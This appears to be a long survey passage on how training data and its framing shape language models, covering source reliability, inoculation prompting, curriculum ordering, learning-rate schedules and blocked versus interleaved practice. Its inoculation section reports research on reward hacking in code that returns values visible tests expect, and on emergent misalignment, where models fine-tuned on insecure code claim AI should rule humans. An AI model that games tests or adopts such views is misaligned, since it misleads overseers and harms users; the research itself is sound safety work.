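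Giving the models a checklist of exactly which checks to make led them to rely less on valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which slightly overstates the effect for some of the models. On a scale where 1 means adopting the dissenter's estimate, the checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18. It therefore helped that model tell them apart, but also made it use valid statistics considerably less.

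Agents (models that carry out a series of actions) have a similar problem with advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) had six recent models look for a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, and pick the one code change that repaired a security hole. Without advice, the models succeeded in about 71 per cent of tasks on average. Advice from another model raised this by 19.9 percentage points when it was helpful and lowered it by 40.6 when it was malicious. With only 24 tasks, the figures for individual models are rough, but malicious advice lowered every model's average.

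When the researchers asked the same agents to rate advice, the agents on average rated malicious suggestions negatively and helpful ones positively. Robinson and colleagues therefore wrote a program that collects these ratings, uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the advisor's worth, and decides whether the agent should listen. With this program, agents did about as well with malicious advice as with no advice, and kept most of the benefit of helpful advice.

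Models also differ greatly in how much they use a source's track record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right more often. The study swapped the two track records, left everything else unchanged, and counted how often the model's choice changed with them.

| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Change in choices when the records swap |
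|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

These choices have no right answer, and a model that ignores the records may still use other evidence. GPT-5.4, for instance, responded strongly to whether two reports rested on independent observations. The models' habits can also change, since adding an explicit principle for weighing the evidence raised the effect of the records by 39 points in one Qwen model and 47 in another. Someone who writes examples into a prompt therefore probably does best to state both why they chose them and what the model should conclude from the choice.

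### What training text reveals about its writers

There is a theoretical argument that training a model to predict the next word can teach it about writers' intentions. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen (2022), makes this argument precise. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Ann owns a poodle" entails "Ann owns a dog". A cooperative writer who wants to inform readers without wasting words has no reason to add the second sentence after the first. A model that predicted such writers perfectly would therefore treat the second sentence much like a plain repetition. Merrill and colleagues proved that, if all the training text came from writers like this, one could work out which sentences entail which from the model's probabilities alone. The model would have learned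 about meaning from what writers leave out, much as a child learns about a toy from what a teacher doesn't show.

Merrill and another group of colleagues tested this on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The models' probabilities predicted entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Merrill and colleagues blame their assumption about writers, since people often state what follows from something they have just said, for example when they explain it. The models had evidently learned something about how writers choose their sentences, but real writers, especially teachers, who repeat themselves on purpose, are more repetitive than the ideal writer in the theory.

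A model can also learn during training which sources to rely on, as Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model on statements that assigned made-up names to famous people, and on questions and answers that used those names. Each statement carried one of two random tags, and only those with the first tag agreed with the answers. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the newly named people better if their statements had carried the first tag.

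The training algorithm treated both kinds of new statement alike, so the difference in how well the network absorbed them came from what it had already learned about the tags. A literal learner would have absorbed both equally. But the tags indicated only how useful earlier statements had been, not why anyone had written them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which sources to rely on, a simpler ability than inferring a teacher's purpose.

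### Inoculation prompting

The best evidence that a stated context changes what a model learns comes from inoculation prompting, which two groups discovered independently. Engineers use it when the training answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They leave the answers unchanged but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

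In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers written in capitalised Spanish. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then tested the model without that instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

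Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), the other group with a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on more practical problems. In one, every training answer was a program that cheated by returning the value that a visible test expected. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such code, a small Qwen model cheated less afterward than it did after ordinary training on the same programs. With two of the four instructions tried, it also solved more problems properly than it had before training, presumably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow requests. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse, so a mere difference between training and test prompts doesn't explain the result.

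The usual explanation starts from the loss, −log P(y | x) for an answer y to a request x. Suppose a model answers an English question in Spanish once in a thousand times. When it is trained on a Spanish answer, the choice of language adds −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the choice of language adds only about 0.1. The gradient shrinks too. In a choice between two languages, the gradient with respect to the model's score for Spanish has size 1 − P, where P is the probability of Spanish, so it drops from 0.999 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

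Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this into symbols for any unwanted trait u. If s is the instruction that asks for it, then approximately

log P(y | x, s) − log P(y | x) = λ · log c(y)

where c(y) measures how clearly the answer shows the trait, and λ is the strength of the instruction. The instruction has already supplied the part of the log-probability that the trait accounts for, so training has to supply only the rest.

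A formula from Wichers and colleagues predicts how much of a trait will remain:

change in the trait = k · (T* − T(s))

T* is the level of the trait in the training answers, T(s) is the untrained model's level when given the instruction, and k is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the training answers show a trait at level 100 and the instruction alone brings the model to 90, the model has only 10 points left to learn, compared with perhaps 100 under an ordinary prompt. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most traits.

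The formula also explains why the method can remove a trait that engineers want. In the same test, Wichers and colleagues trained the model on answers that were both playful and brief, and an instruction to be brief removed only the brevity. When they trained it on empathetic and playful answers, an instruction to be playful removed both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already made the model's answers similar to the training answers in both respects.

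### The same code with a different purpose

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had already found a similar result when requests stated a purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task emergent misalignment. As a control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version still learned to write insecure code, but it almost never gave harmful answers to the other questions.

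A human pupil would probably react similarly. Someone who learns to pick locks from a locksmith, to help customers who have lost their keys, draws different conclusions about the trade from someone who learns it from a burglar. But besides stating a good purpose, the educational requests asked for insecure code, which made the insecure answers less surprising, as an inoculation prompt does. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational version behaved much like inoculated ones, and concluded that the educational setting is a form of inoculation.

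A blunter prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", also reduced emergent misalignment with three sets of training data. One set contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and nothing harmful. A nearly neutral prompt about writing code did not reduce emergent misalignment with the insecure-code data. The description also has to fit the pattern in the examples. When insecure code appeared only after a certain trigger, the "malicious" prompt had little effect. A prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when the request contained an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't name the token.

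### Where inoculation leaks

Studies from 2026 have found that an unwanted trait can come back even when the prompt doesn't request it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained five models on six pairs of traits, such as French paired with capital letters, or technical vocabulary paired with harmful financial advice. After inoculation, the unwanted trait still appeared under unrelated prompts, and the wanted one was weaker than after training on clean examples. They point out that if every training example carries the inoculation instruction, the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it.

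Their remedy relies on contrast, a method familiar to teachers. They took a small set of clean examples, 5 per cent of the data, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. This reduced the leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did, even when ordinary inoculation repeated the same clean examples just as often. Examples wrongly marked as clean substantially increased the leakage, so they have to be selected carefully. Without further measures, the models also still showed the unwanted trait when someone asked for it.

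Wichers and colleagues add that engineers must know about an unwanted trait before they can describe it, and that inoculation's protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation also made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked.

### Purpose or surprise

These results have two possible explanations. The model might infer why the trainer wanted such answers. If the prompt says the insecure code is for a security class, for example, the model might learn that insecure code has innocent uses. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar, that inoculation may work by "explaining away" a malign intent the model perceives in the data. Or the prompt might only make the answers less surprising, which leads to a smaller update whatever the trainer intended.

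Several results support the surprise explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the untrained model also tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction can work without stating a purpose. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish after the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals, and neither explanation accounts for this.

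In the fifth case, the instructions protected the Qwen model even though none of them had made it cheat on its code before training. This does not rule out the surprise reading, because the researchers counted only the programs that the model produced. An instruction that raised the probability of cheating from one in a billion to one in a million would not change that count, but it would reduce the loss by about 6.9, as in the Spanish example. The instructions may also have become more effective during training, as the model learned to follow requests. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, which is harder to explain under either reading. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against agreeing with users' mistakes much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

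In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a model an explanation for bad training examples before it saw them. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. Notes in the documents give research as the reason. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using prompts that put it in quarantine mode. Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misbehaviour was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the other model.

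The prompt therefore worked only because the model had learned what it meant. This fits the purpose reading and the surprise reading equally well, because the documents also made misbehaviour in quarantine mode more predictable. Prompts similar to the training ones brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the special token, so the modes were less separate than one would expect if the model had fully understood the explanation. The method did no better than ordinary inoculation, and it didn't work reliably in either a smaller or a larger model from the same family.

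An experiment to separate the two readings would need two prompts that make the same insecure code equally probable, one in which the code is for a security class and one in which it is for an attack on a hospital. Misalignment should spread equally little after both if only surprise matters, but more after the hospital prompt if the model infers a purpose. None of these studies made that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, which reduced the spread even though it gave about the worst motive possible. That favours surprise, although the model could also have learned to play a malicious role only when the prompt was present.

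## Training from easy to hard

After choosing examples, a teacher has to order them, and human pupils usually get the easy ones first. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) traces experiments on this ordering back to 1927, when dogs learned a visual task with and without easy steps beforehand. Today nearly all laboratory animals start with an easy version of their task, because training often fails without it. Neural networks learn most things from examples in random order, so sorting the examples by difficulty is less obviously useful for them.

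### The procedure and its history

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe a curriculum as three choices. A scoring function gives every example a difficulty, an order says which end of the scale comes first, and a pacing function says how many of the sorted examples the network may draw from at each step. A simple pacing function for N examples and T steps is

g(t) = N · min(1, b + (1 − b) · t / (aT))

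where b is the share of the data available at the start and a is the point in training at which all of it is available. With 50,000 pictures, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the network starts with the 10,000 easiest pictures, has 35,000 at the halfway point, and has them all after 80 per cent of the steps.

An example's difficulty score often comes from another network. It can be that network's loss on the example, the point in training after which it always got the example right, or how often networks trained without the example get it right.

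The idea came to neural networks from research on language. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when its training included complex sentences from the start, and succeeded when it began with simple ones. But in 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that a similar network learned at least as well when trained on the full language from the start, and that starting with simple sentences hurt learning more as they made the language more like English. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the approach curriculum learning and found that networks learned to classify shapes better if they saw squares and circles before rectangles and ellipses.

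### Why it might help

Bengio's group suggested that easy examples give a smoother loss with fewer poor solutions where the network can get stuck. Training on them first would then bring the network close to a good solution before it sees the hard examples. Easy examples may also be less noisy, which would make early training steps more consistently move in the right direction. Some lessons also have prerequisites, as when a pupil must learn to subtract before learning long division.

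Saglietti and colleagues worked out the effect of noise exactly, for a task that goes back to Bengio's paper. A "teacher" network labels each input as positive or negative, but uses only half of the input's features. A "student" network has to learn which half matters. In easy examples, the irrelevant features are all zero. In hard ones, they vary as much as the relevant features do. The student's accuracy is

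accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin( R / √(T · (Q₁ + Δ · Q₂)) )

Here R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, T is the squared size of the teacher's weights, Q₁ and Q₂ are the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant features. If the student has copied the relevant weights perfectly (R = T = Q₁ = 1) but also has irrelevant weights of the same size (Q₂ = 1), its accuracy falls from 100 per cent on easy examples (Δ = 0) to 75 per cent on hard ones (Δ = 1).

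Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. An easy example therefore changes only the relevant weights, so the student can adjust these before it sees noisy examples. If the student sees each example once, easy-to-hard order speeds up learning but barely raises final accuracy. The advantage disappears when all the features matter. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' model of people teaching a robot, in which starting with extreme examples helps only if there are irrelevant features to rule out. When the student starts with large random weights, showing hard examples first can work best, which may explain some of the contradictory results in the literature.

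The theory predicts something different when the student goes over each part of the data until it stops improving. The loss in this task has a single lowest point, and the student ends up at the lowest point for whatever data it trained on last. Nothing remains of the easy phase. Saglietti and colleagues restore its influence by adding a penalty for moving away from the weights that the easy phase produced. A one-weight version shows how this works. If the easy phase ended at weight e and the hard data alone would lead to h, then minimising ½(w − h)² + (γ/2)(w − e)² gives

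w = (h + γe) / (1 + γ)

When γ = 0, the result is h regardless of what the student learned before. When γ is positive, the easy phase affects the result, and in the full model this could improve accuracy considerably. A pupil knows that the early chapters are there to support the later ones, but an ordinary training program lacks this information, so in this theory an engineer has to write it into the loss.

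### Thousands of orders for pictures

Wu and colleagues trained over 25,000 networks to classify images. On two standard sets of small pictures, they tried 180 pacing functions, which set how fast the training set grows, with three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and random. The random order also used a growing training set but ignored difficulty.

Many of these 540 combinations beat the average ordinary run, which might have been mistaken for success in a smaller study. But the best of 540 attempts will look good by luck alone. When Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training the same number of attempts and compared the best results from each, no order or pacing function did significantly better than ordinary training, and random order did as well as the other two orders.

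One reason may be that networks already learn easy examples first. Under ordinary shuffled training, networks of similar design learned to classify pictures in much the same order. Sorting the pictures from easy to hard barely changed that order, but sorting them from hard to easy did change it.

Order did matter in two situations. When Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, easy-to-hard order improved accuracy and hard-to-easy order did not. At 352 steps, even random order with a growing training set beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of examples. Easy-to-hard order was also clearly better when between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels were wrong. At two of the noise levels, though, the best pacing functions left out the wrongly labelled pictures entirely, which is choosing examples rather than ordering them.

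### Curricula for language models

Language models should probably benefit more from training that goes from easy to hard. They usually read each text only once, and much of the text is of poor quality, so their training is closer to the short and noisy conditions than to the standard one.

The 2023 BabyLM competition asked teams to train language models on no more words than a child hears, either 10 million or 100 million. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, more than tried any other method. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for a model to predict. Some enlarged the vocabulary gradually or made the prediction task harder over time. Most found no consistent improvement, and one team won an award for carefully testing many curricula and showing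 that none helped consistently.

One of the 13 won one of the three tracks, but it is poor evidence for easy-to-hard order because it trained on one source at a time and reshuffled the order of the sources on every pass. It also built new training samples by combining chunks of text from different places. Nor is the competition a good test of reading everything once, since the organisers' baseline models went through the text 20 times and the most successful team made hundreds of passes. Repeated passes are closer to the condition in which Saglietti and colleagues predict no benefit.

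Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained models with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, sorted by one of six measures: how well it compresses, how varied its vocabulary is, a readability formula, its length, its number of tokens per word, and how hard it is for another model to predict. With five of the six, the models trained on sorted text were ahead of the one trained on shuffled text for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and most ended level or slightly ahead. Sorting by how hard the text is to predict did badly towards the end, probably because the hardest text to predict on the web is often garbage.

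Their best results came from using the curriculum as a warm-up, with 10 billion sorted tokens followed by 10 billion shuffled ones. A model that started with text sorted by vocabulary finished 2.6 per cent above the baseline, or 3.5 per cent if the second phase started from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) instead of the last. The advantage also appeared in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and was still about 3.1 per cent in a run of 100 billion tokens.

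Zhang and colleagues tested whether the early lead came only from training on better text first. They shuffled the text that a model trained in sorted order had used before its peak, then trained a new model on it. The new model beat the baseline but not the model trained in sorted order, so both the selection and the order seem to have helped. But strict progress from easy to hard was not always necessary. With the compression measure, cycling from easy to hard ten times during training also worked well, reaching 2.2 per cent above the baseline.

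Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained much longer, on 300 billion tokens, with models of 14 to 410 million parameters. They sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. One thing they tracked was the gradient noise scale,

B = (total variance of the gradient across examples) / (squared length of the average gradient)

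If B is 100, the program has to average about 100 examples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. For the smallest models, up to 70 million parameters, B was often lower with sorted text. Models of up to 160 million parameters trained on shuffled text also got worse late in training, with signs that their output layer had run out of capacity. Those trained on sorted text mostly avoided this. The difference between sorted and shuffled text had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters. It was also small at 1 billion, where the only sorting method tested against shuffling was by verb variety.

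The benefit that Zhang and colleagues saw came early and shrank, while the one Elgaar and Amiri saw appeared only late. At 10 to 60 billion tokens, Elgaar and Amiri's orders gave similar results. The two benefits seem to be different effects, the first a faster start and the second protection against a failure peculiar to very small models. Sorting also didn't help with everything. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order lost much of the gain in accuracy, so direction mattered, but even the reversed order kept the output layer healthier than shuffling did.

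### The learning rate gets in the way

Changing the order of the examples also changes how much the model learns from each one. The training program multiplies every gradient by the learning rate, which engineers normally lower during training, often almost to zero. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that a 610-million-parameter model whose rate fell to zero did better than one that trained on two and a half times as much text with a rate that stopped at a tenth of its peak. Small steps at the end average out the noise that large steps leave behind, but they also mean that the model learns little from the last examples.

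Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured the conflict with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted 30 billion tokens by quality instead of difficulty, with the worst text first. The standard schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a gradient at the end moved the weights 300 times less than the same gradient at the peak. With a constant rate, sorting gave a much lower loss than shuffling. With the usual decay, the advantage mostly vanished. (The loss was measured on high-quality text, which favours any model that has just been reading some.)

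Luo and colleagues then kept the rate constant and averaged the weights of the last six checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the steps. The average scores on eight standard tests were:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

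The differences are small, but sorting and averaging clearly work better together than either alone. In a more realistic test, where only the later data was high quality, a milder decay combined with averaging gained more than 1.6 points over standard training.

This makes older results on curricula harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during their short runs, so the easy-to-hard order also gave the easy pictures more weight than the hard ones, and some of the gain may have come from that weighting. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a constant rate, but their gains might shrink under the learning-rate decay that most developers use.

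### Why the best text comes last

Developers of language models do follow one kind of curriculum, saving their best material for the end of training, as the Allen Institute did with the mathematics and code in Olmo 3's midtraining. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, found that giving valued sources a larger share of the last tenth of training consistently improved a 2.7-billion-parameter test model. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) found that finishing pretraining on high-scoring text helped regardless of what came first, while starting on it and finishing on something else was no better than shuffling.

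A school would hardly keep its best textbook for the final term. The case for doing so with a network rests on how training works. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, model good text as text with less noise and derive the error that remains after training for a time T:

error ≈ T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t) / b(t) dt

The first term shrinks as the model learns, at a speed s that depends on the task. The second adds up the noise σ² from every moment t, divided by the batch size b (the number of examples that the program averages in one step) and multiplied by the learning rate η. K determines how much old noise still matters. In one case, K(u) = (u + 1)^(−1.5), so noise from 99 time units before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise at the very end. Later training shrinks the effect of earlier bad text, so the cleanest text should come last.

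That conclusion assumes a constant batch size. The theory predicts that for some tasks, the timing of the good text makes no difference if the batch size grows in the way that best suppresses noise. The theory also suggests making batches smaller when the good text arrives, to get more steps out of it, and larger again at the end. On a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over one standard schedule and 2.98 over another. The assumption about noise is open to dispute, though. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, proposes that good text makes gradients more varied, which helps a model escape poor solutions.

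Saving the best text for the end can backfire when the learning rate is already low. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this in over 250 runs. In one set, a model that had already read 200 billion tokens of web text trained on another 21 billion, of which a tenth was mathematics. The mathematics could come all at once at the end, or start earlier and share the time with web text. The amount stays the same, so its share determines when it has to start. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the start in turn determines how large the steps are while the model reads mathematics:

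| Share of mathematics once it starts | Point at which it starts | Average learning rate from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% of the way through | 5% of the initial rate |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% |

When the learning rate fell throughout training, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with other data gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but the ranking reversed when the rate was constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics arrived and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining training time. This held in all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate.

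A developer's report, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Using more curated text in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but a slightly worse score than no change when the rate had been falling throughout. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to find where to place good text. It runs the finished model over its training text in the original order and looks for the stretch with the lowest loss, hypothesizing that good text would have had the most effect there. With some learning-rate schedules, that stretch comes well before the end of training.

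### Easy for whom?

The meaning of "easy" remains open. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025) treated articles that people had written in simple English for Wikipedia as easy, and paired them with the ordinary articles on the same subjects. They trained a tiny language model 15 times with each order and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words the model has left to choose from, so lower is better.

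| Order | All text | Simple text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 69.6 | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| Simple, then ordinary | 65.3 | 57.8 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary, then simple | 70.3 | 59.2 | 81.7 |
| Short sentences first | 69.1 | 63.8 | 76.4 |
| Common words first | 66.7 | 62.5 | 74.1 |
| Best readability score first | 68.1 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
| Random, with a growing training set | 68.1 | 63.1 | 75.2 |

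Training on simple articles first gave the best overall result, while ordering by any of the computed measures was not significantly better than shuffling. The model that started with simple articles also did best on simple text, even though its second phase contained none, so it kept something from the first phase, unlike the student in Saglietti and colleagues' theory. But putting common words first scored within 1.4 points of ordering by the human labels, and did slightly better on ordinary text. The model that started with simple articles also trained for about 17 per cent more steps than the shuffled one, which may account for part of its lead.

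The computed measures could not reproduce the human labels. For example, "The history of poker is the subject of some debate" comes from an ordinary article, although its words are more common than those in "Today, most automotive diesels are turbocharged", which comes from a simple one. Different measures of difficulty also give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how hard a text is for a model to predict and most of the other properties they computed, including readability.

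Elgaar and Amiri did find that their word-based scores agreed with a model's loss, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.76. But the text that these scores put first included a lot of computer code and structured data, which no child would start with. Code is easy to predict because it is repetitive, and a formula that counts verbs rates it as easy because it contains few of them. Sorting by these scores also changed the order in which the model trained on different sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training on code before prose.

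Difficulty rankings based on networks match one another rather better. Wu and colleagues found that different ways of scoring pictures by a network's performance gave similar rankings, at least for networks of similar design. An engineer building a curriculum would therefore probably do better to rank examples by another network's performance than by a readability formula, provided that the hard examples aren't simply bad ones.

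A fixed ranking still doesn't account for how far the learner has progressed, as a good tutor would. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that sorted examples by when a reference model had learned them, then resumed training from a checkpoint with extra examples from one part of the ranking. Examples the model was about to learn helped most, while those it had long since mastered or wasn't ready for helped little. As training went on, the useful examples came from later in the ranking.

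## Practice, difficulty and feedback

A teacher who sets exercises decides how to group them, how hard to make them and how to respond to the pupil's attempts. Machine learners don't always react to these decisions as people do. For example, the same network can benefit from grouped exercises in its prompt but forget most of what it learns from them when training on them updates its weights.

### Grouped or mixed practice

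A teacher with twenty addition and twenty subtraction problems can set all the additions first (blocked practice) or shuffle the two kinds (interleaved practice). Which works better for people depends partly on the material. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) cites an experiment by Sharon Noh and colleagues in which people learned to sort items with two features into two categories. When one feature alone determined the category, people learned better from blocked practice, by 0.47 standard deviations. When the category depended on both features together, they learned better from interleaved practice, by 0.33 standard deviations. Seeing similar examples in a row seems to make a simple rule easier to spot. When there is no such rule, people learn more gradually, and mixing the examples helps.

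An ordinary network does badly with blocked practice in both cases. It stores everything it learns in the same weights, and each training step changes them only to reduce the loss on the current examples. Suppose a network trains on items from category A and then category B. During the second block, it can reduce its loss to zero by answering "B" to everything, because it no longer sees any items from A. The new learning overwrites the old, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If the examples are shuffled, the next item from A soon corrects any step that made the network worse at recognising A.

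Russin and colleagues tested whether a single network could show both human patterns. In their version of the sorting task, items had two features with eight possible values each, which made 64 items. The network practised on 16 items from each category. In the rule version, one feature determined the category. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so both features mattered.

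Their second task came from an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined the column and animal the row, or the other way round. Learners saw only nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and had to work out the rest. For example, if the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator is in row 2, the blue alligator must be in column 3, row 2. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could do this, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. Russin and colleagues added a version with the grid turned by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates.

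They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in two ways. Some started with random weights and learned a single task through in-weight learning. Others first practised on 12,000 different tasks of the same form, each with its examples in the prompt, until they could learn a new task from the prompt alone. An earlier version of the study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the accuracies:

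| Task | How the network learned | Tested on | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, one feature | In its weights | Practised items | 50.0% | 100% |
| Categories, one feature | In context | New items | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Categories, rotated | In its weights | Practised items | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| Categories, rotated | In context | New items | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Animals, straight grid | In its weights | Practised pairs | 44.6% | 100% |
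| Animals, straight grid | In context | New pairs | 100% | 23.3% |
| Animals, rotated grid | In its weights | Practised pairs | 50.7% | 100% |
| Animals, rotated grid | In context | New pairs | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A score of 50 per cent after blocked practice is what a network would get if it remembered the whole second block and none of the first. Interleaved practice with the animals stopped the networks from forgetting and led to perfect scores, but those networks failed on the 16 combinations they hadn't practised, so they hadn't learned the rule.

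Both human patterns appeared when the weights of the networks that could learn in context were also trained on a new task. When the task had a simple rule and the examples came in blocks, the networks got the answers right from the prompt, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. On the rotated tasks, they made many errors, which led to large changes in the weights, and blocked practice again caused forgetting. After blocked practice on the rotated categories, they got 61.8 per cent of the practised items right, compared with 100 per cent after interleaved practice.

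The earlier practice of these networks favoured blocks, since all 12,000 tasks had a simple rule and presented the examples in blocks. When Russin and colleagues used rotated animal tasks for the earlier practice instead, the networks could learn new rotated tasks in context, again better from blocks, but did poorly on the straight grid. Which rules counted as simple therefore depended on what the network had practised. The animal result also rests on few networks, because Russin and colleagues excluded any that scored below 90 per cent in context. The number of answers they report corresponds to only three of the original ten.

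Language models provide a better test, because nobody had trained them on these tasks in blocks. With the nine pairs in its prompt, Llama 2 got 93.9 per cent of the new combinations right when the pairs came in blocks and 83.0 per cent when they were mixed. GPT-3.5 got 96.3 and 78.8 per cent, but this difference was not statistically reliable, because there were only 80 answers per condition. Neither model did well on the rotated grid. Russin and colleagues suggest that people tend to write about related things together, so a model trained on their text learns to draw conclusions from consecutive examples. If so, these models learned from ordinary text to use the kind of structure that teachers put into a lesson. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may solve the straight grid in either order.

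An engineer can get the benefits of both grouped and mixed practice, because the order of examples within a prompt is separate from the order of the training steps. Russin and colleagues tried grouping the examples within each prompt while mixing the questions from one training step to the next. On the straight grid, the networks got the new combinations right and did not forget the old ones. With mixed prompts and grouped training steps, they did badly at both. A teacher can't separate the two orders, because a human pupil has only one stream of experience.

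However, a network that already gets the answers right by learning from its prompt has little loss to reduce, so it stores little in its weights. In the 2025 version of the study, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's access to some of the examples in its prompt. The network learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it remembered more when they later tested it without any examples. They compare this with experiments in which people learned quickly when they had few things to keep in mind, but remembered less afterwards.

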